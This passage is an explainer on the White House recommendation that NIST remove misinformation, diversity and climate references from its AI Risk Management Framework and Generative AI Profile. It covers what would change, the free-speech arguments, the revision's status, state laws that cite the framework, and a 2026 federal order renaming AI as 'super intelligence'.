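The recommendation did not change the framework's text, which only NIST can do by publishing a new version. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, stressed that the plan's key proposals were "just that — proposals". Trump signed three executive orders on the same day to carry out other parts of the plan, but none was aimed at the framework. They covered permits for data centres, exports of American AI, and ideological bias in the models that the government buys.

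Elsewhere in the plan, the officials asked NIST for more guidance on AI. They blamed slow adoption in fields such as health care partly on "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards" and recommended that NIST lead efforts to develop national standards for particular industries. They also wanted NIST to publish guidelines that agencies could use to evaluate AI systems.

### What the edit would remove

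The three subjects are much less prominent in the AI RMF than the recommendation suggests. The table shows where they appear in the framework and in the Generative AI Profile. It leaves out words inside the framework's diagrams.

| Subject | AI RMF 1.0 | Generative AI Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | No mention | At least four passages: the definition of one risk, a longer discussion of it, and suggested actions under MAP 5.1 and MEASURE 1.1 |
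| Diversity, equity and inclusion | The full phrase appears twice, in the heading of GOVERN 3 and in a list of experts in Appendix A; GOVERN 3.1 and MAP 1.2 cover demographic diversity | Demographic diversity appears in MAP 1.2 and in an action beneath it |
| Climate change | No mention by name; MEASURE 2.12 covers environmental impact, and MAP 1.1 mentions effects on "the planet" | Carbon emissions appear in the discussion of environmental impacts |

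When the plan came out, CSET pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation or disinformation. NIST therefore has nothing to delete on that subject from the document the White House named. The officials may have been using "framework" loosely to include its companion documents, since the Profile's full title begins with the framework's name.

If NIST removed only the named terms from the AI RMF, it would have to change two phrases. One is in the heading of GOVERN 3, a category that asks organisations to prioritise "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes". The other is in a list of people who might help design an AI system. NIST could keep the wording of all 72 subcategories, which describe the results an organisation should aim for.

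NIST might go further and remove related ideas. It could drop the advice in GOVERN 3.1 that a diverse team should inform decisions about risk, and the call in MAP 1.2 for demographic diversity among the people who study how a system will be used. It could also delete MEASURE 2.12, on the environmental impact of training and managing AI models, and the reference to the planet in MAP 1.1. That would still leave 68 subcategories unchanged, including everything under *manage*. NIST would also have to edit the explanatory chapters, which mention diverse teams or viewpoints in about ten places and the environment in about a dozen.

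The hospital that wanted software to flag tumours would notice little difference. It would still decide who was responsible for the tool, test it on past scans, compare its errors across groups of patients and monitor it after installation. It would lose one suggestion about who should sit on the team making these decisions and another about considering the software's energy use.

The 2020 Act allows the deletions that the White House asked for, but it would not let NIST remove fairness and bias on the grounds that they belong to the same subject as diversity. In MEASURE 2.11, NIST asks organisations to evaluate fairness and bias, and it explains in the framework that fairness "includes concerns for equality and equity". NIST could rewrite that explanation under the Act.

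Removing the word "misinformation" would affect the Profile more, because at least two of its 212 suggested actions use the term. One is for organisations to identify harms such as misinformation and deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. The other is to use tools that look for patterns associated with misinformation or manipulation.

If NIST removed information integrity, the whole risk that contains the word, the effect would be much larger. NIST attaches that label to at least 39 actions, many of them about tracing where digital content came from. They include the two fact-checking actions that would help a hospital test software for summarising patients' records. The White House did not ask for such a broad deletion, and its recommendation does not name the Profile.

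### Free speech and real harms

The administration's stated concern is free speech. Its plan includes the recommendation in a section on protecting "Free Speech and American Values". There, the administration argued that developers should build AI with freedom of expression in mind and that government policy should not interfere. It also wanted the AI that agencies buy to reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas".

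They did not explain how voluntary guidance on risk would restrict speech, but there is a reasonable argument that it could. Companies often follow NIST's advice to show customers, regulators and courts that they have been careful. If NIST treats misinformation as a risk, a company may decide it is safest to stop its system from producing disputed claims, some of which may be true. The Profile's suggestion about detecting patterns of misinformation best supports this argument, because it does not specify who should decide what counts as misinformation.

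The argument works less well for the other subjects. Estimating how much electricity a model uses does not stop anyone from speaking. The advice on diverse teams concerns who takes part in risk decisions, and its critics are more likely to worry about choosing staff by demographic group than about censorship.

The main objection to the deletions is that companies and other users would lose official guidance on preparing for real harms. In the Profile, NIST gives the example of a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon, which spread widely online and briefly lowered the stock market. It also cites an estimate that training one language model can emit as much carbon as 300 return flights across the United States.

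NIST also gives a practical reason for diverse teams, arguing in the framework that they share their assumptions more openly, which helps an organisation find problems. At the hospital, for example, someone from a small ethnic group might be the first to ask whether the past scans include enough patients from that group to test the software properly.

The law firm Arnold & Porter advised in its *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that companies relying on the AI RMF might have to supplement it themselves if they still wanted protection against risks in these areas. That would be easy for a large bank but harder for a small firm that uses NIST's guidance because it has no AI specialists of its own.

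Users would lose very little if NIST deleted two phrases from the AI RMF, but they would lose a good deal of useful advice if it took information integrity out of the Profile. Much of that advice has no obvious connection with censorship.

Even in the Profile, NIST could follow the White House's instruction exactly and keep its warnings about disinformation, because the instruction named only misinformation. NIST uses "misinformation" for false or misleading content that people spread without meaning to deceive, and "disinformation" for deliberate deception. The administration does accept that fake content can do harm. Elsewhere in the Action Plan, according to CSET, officials warned that AI-generated media creates "novel challenges to the legal system" and proposed ways to help courts deal with fabricated evidence.

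### Where the revision stands

NIST has confirmed that it is acting on the recommendation. In June 2026, its main page for the framework carried the notice "The AI RMF 1.0 is being revised" next to a download link for the existing version. In August, NIST wrote on its AI Resource Center that a revised version was in progress and listed the three subjects the White House wanted removed. Below that notice, it still displayed the original executive summary, including the passages on inequitable outcomes and harm to the planet.

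By early December 2026, more than sixteen months had passed since the Action Plan, a long time for an edit that could involve only two phrases. NIST may be planning wider changes, especially given how much AI has advanced since January 2023, or the work may have been a low priority. NIST has not given a publication date.

When NIST published the framework, it committed to updating it through a process open to anyone interested, and to recording every change in a table with a version number, date and description. If NIST follows this process, users will be able to see how extensive the revision is and what it removed. They can also save a copy of version 1.0 now and keep using any part that NIST later deletes, because the framework is voluntary and already lets organisations choose the subcategories that suit them.

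NIST has meanwhile continued to build on the framework. On 7 April 2026 it released a concept note, or early outline, for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. NIST said the profile would guide operators towards specific ways of managing risk when they use AI. An electricity company, for example, might want advice on what to do if a system that predicts demand fails during a storm.

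Biden had also wanted to bring the AI RMF into critical infrastructure, but the new profile would do so only as voluntary guidance. The profile is good evidence that NIST still treats the framework as current, because a profile depends on the framework it applies.

### Laws and bills that use the framework

Lawmakers also continue to treat NIST's documents as current. In 2026, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed a bill that would require federal agencies to use the AI RMF. If Congress passed the bill, a later president could not cancel that requirement by executive order, unlike the requirements in Biden's order.

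Some states have gone further by writing NIST's guidance into law. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It offers a defence to a company that discovers a violation through its own internal review and has otherwise substantially complied with the latest version of the Generative AI Profile or another recognised AI risk framework. This gives companies in Texas a legal reason to keep following NIST's guidance.

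Because the Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of the Profile, NIST could change what the defence requires without a vote by the Texas legislature. If NIST removed the Profile's advice on misinformation, companies in Texas could qualify for the defence without following that advice.

Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, referred companies that used AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to the latest version of the AI RMF, among other standards. In 2025 legislators postponed the law before it took effect, to allow time to rework it. The 2024 wording is therefore not a reliable guide to what companies in Colorado must do now.

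The Action Plan does not cancel such state laws. Arnold & Porter doubted that the administration had the tools to free companies from the growing number of state and local AI rules, or from other countries' rules.

### When "AI" becomes "super intelligence"

The framework is now also harder to find on government websites because agencies are changing what they call AI under Trump's September 2026 order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order leaves existing laws unchanged, according to Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026), so the 2020 Act still requires a framework for "trustworthy artificial intelligence systems".

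Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new legal definition. That period ended on 28 November, but a draft alone would not change the Act.

NIST has begun to use the new term for new work. On 9 November, NIST (2026) announced a draft "SI Report" on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that trick or corrupt AI systems, and invited comments until 18 December. NIST published earlier editions of this guide as AI 100-2 but numbered the new draft SP 2400-102.

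The AI RMF is numbered AI 100-1, so its next edition could also appear with a new number and "super intelligence" in the title. Anyone who searched for the old name might then find only version 1.0 and think NIST had stopped work on the framework. A new title could also cause legal problems, because the Texas law refers to the Generative AI Profile by its full name. A court would probably accept a renamed edition as the most recent version, but a company might have to argue for that.

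Names are likely to remain inconsistent for a while. In December, Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI", although Trump had called people who did not use the new term "the enemy". When NIST renamed its main AI page in September, it left the framework's name unchanged in the menu. If that name changes later, the new label alone would not be evidence that NIST had withdrawn or replaced the framework, so users should check whether NIST has announced a withdrawal or published a replacement.
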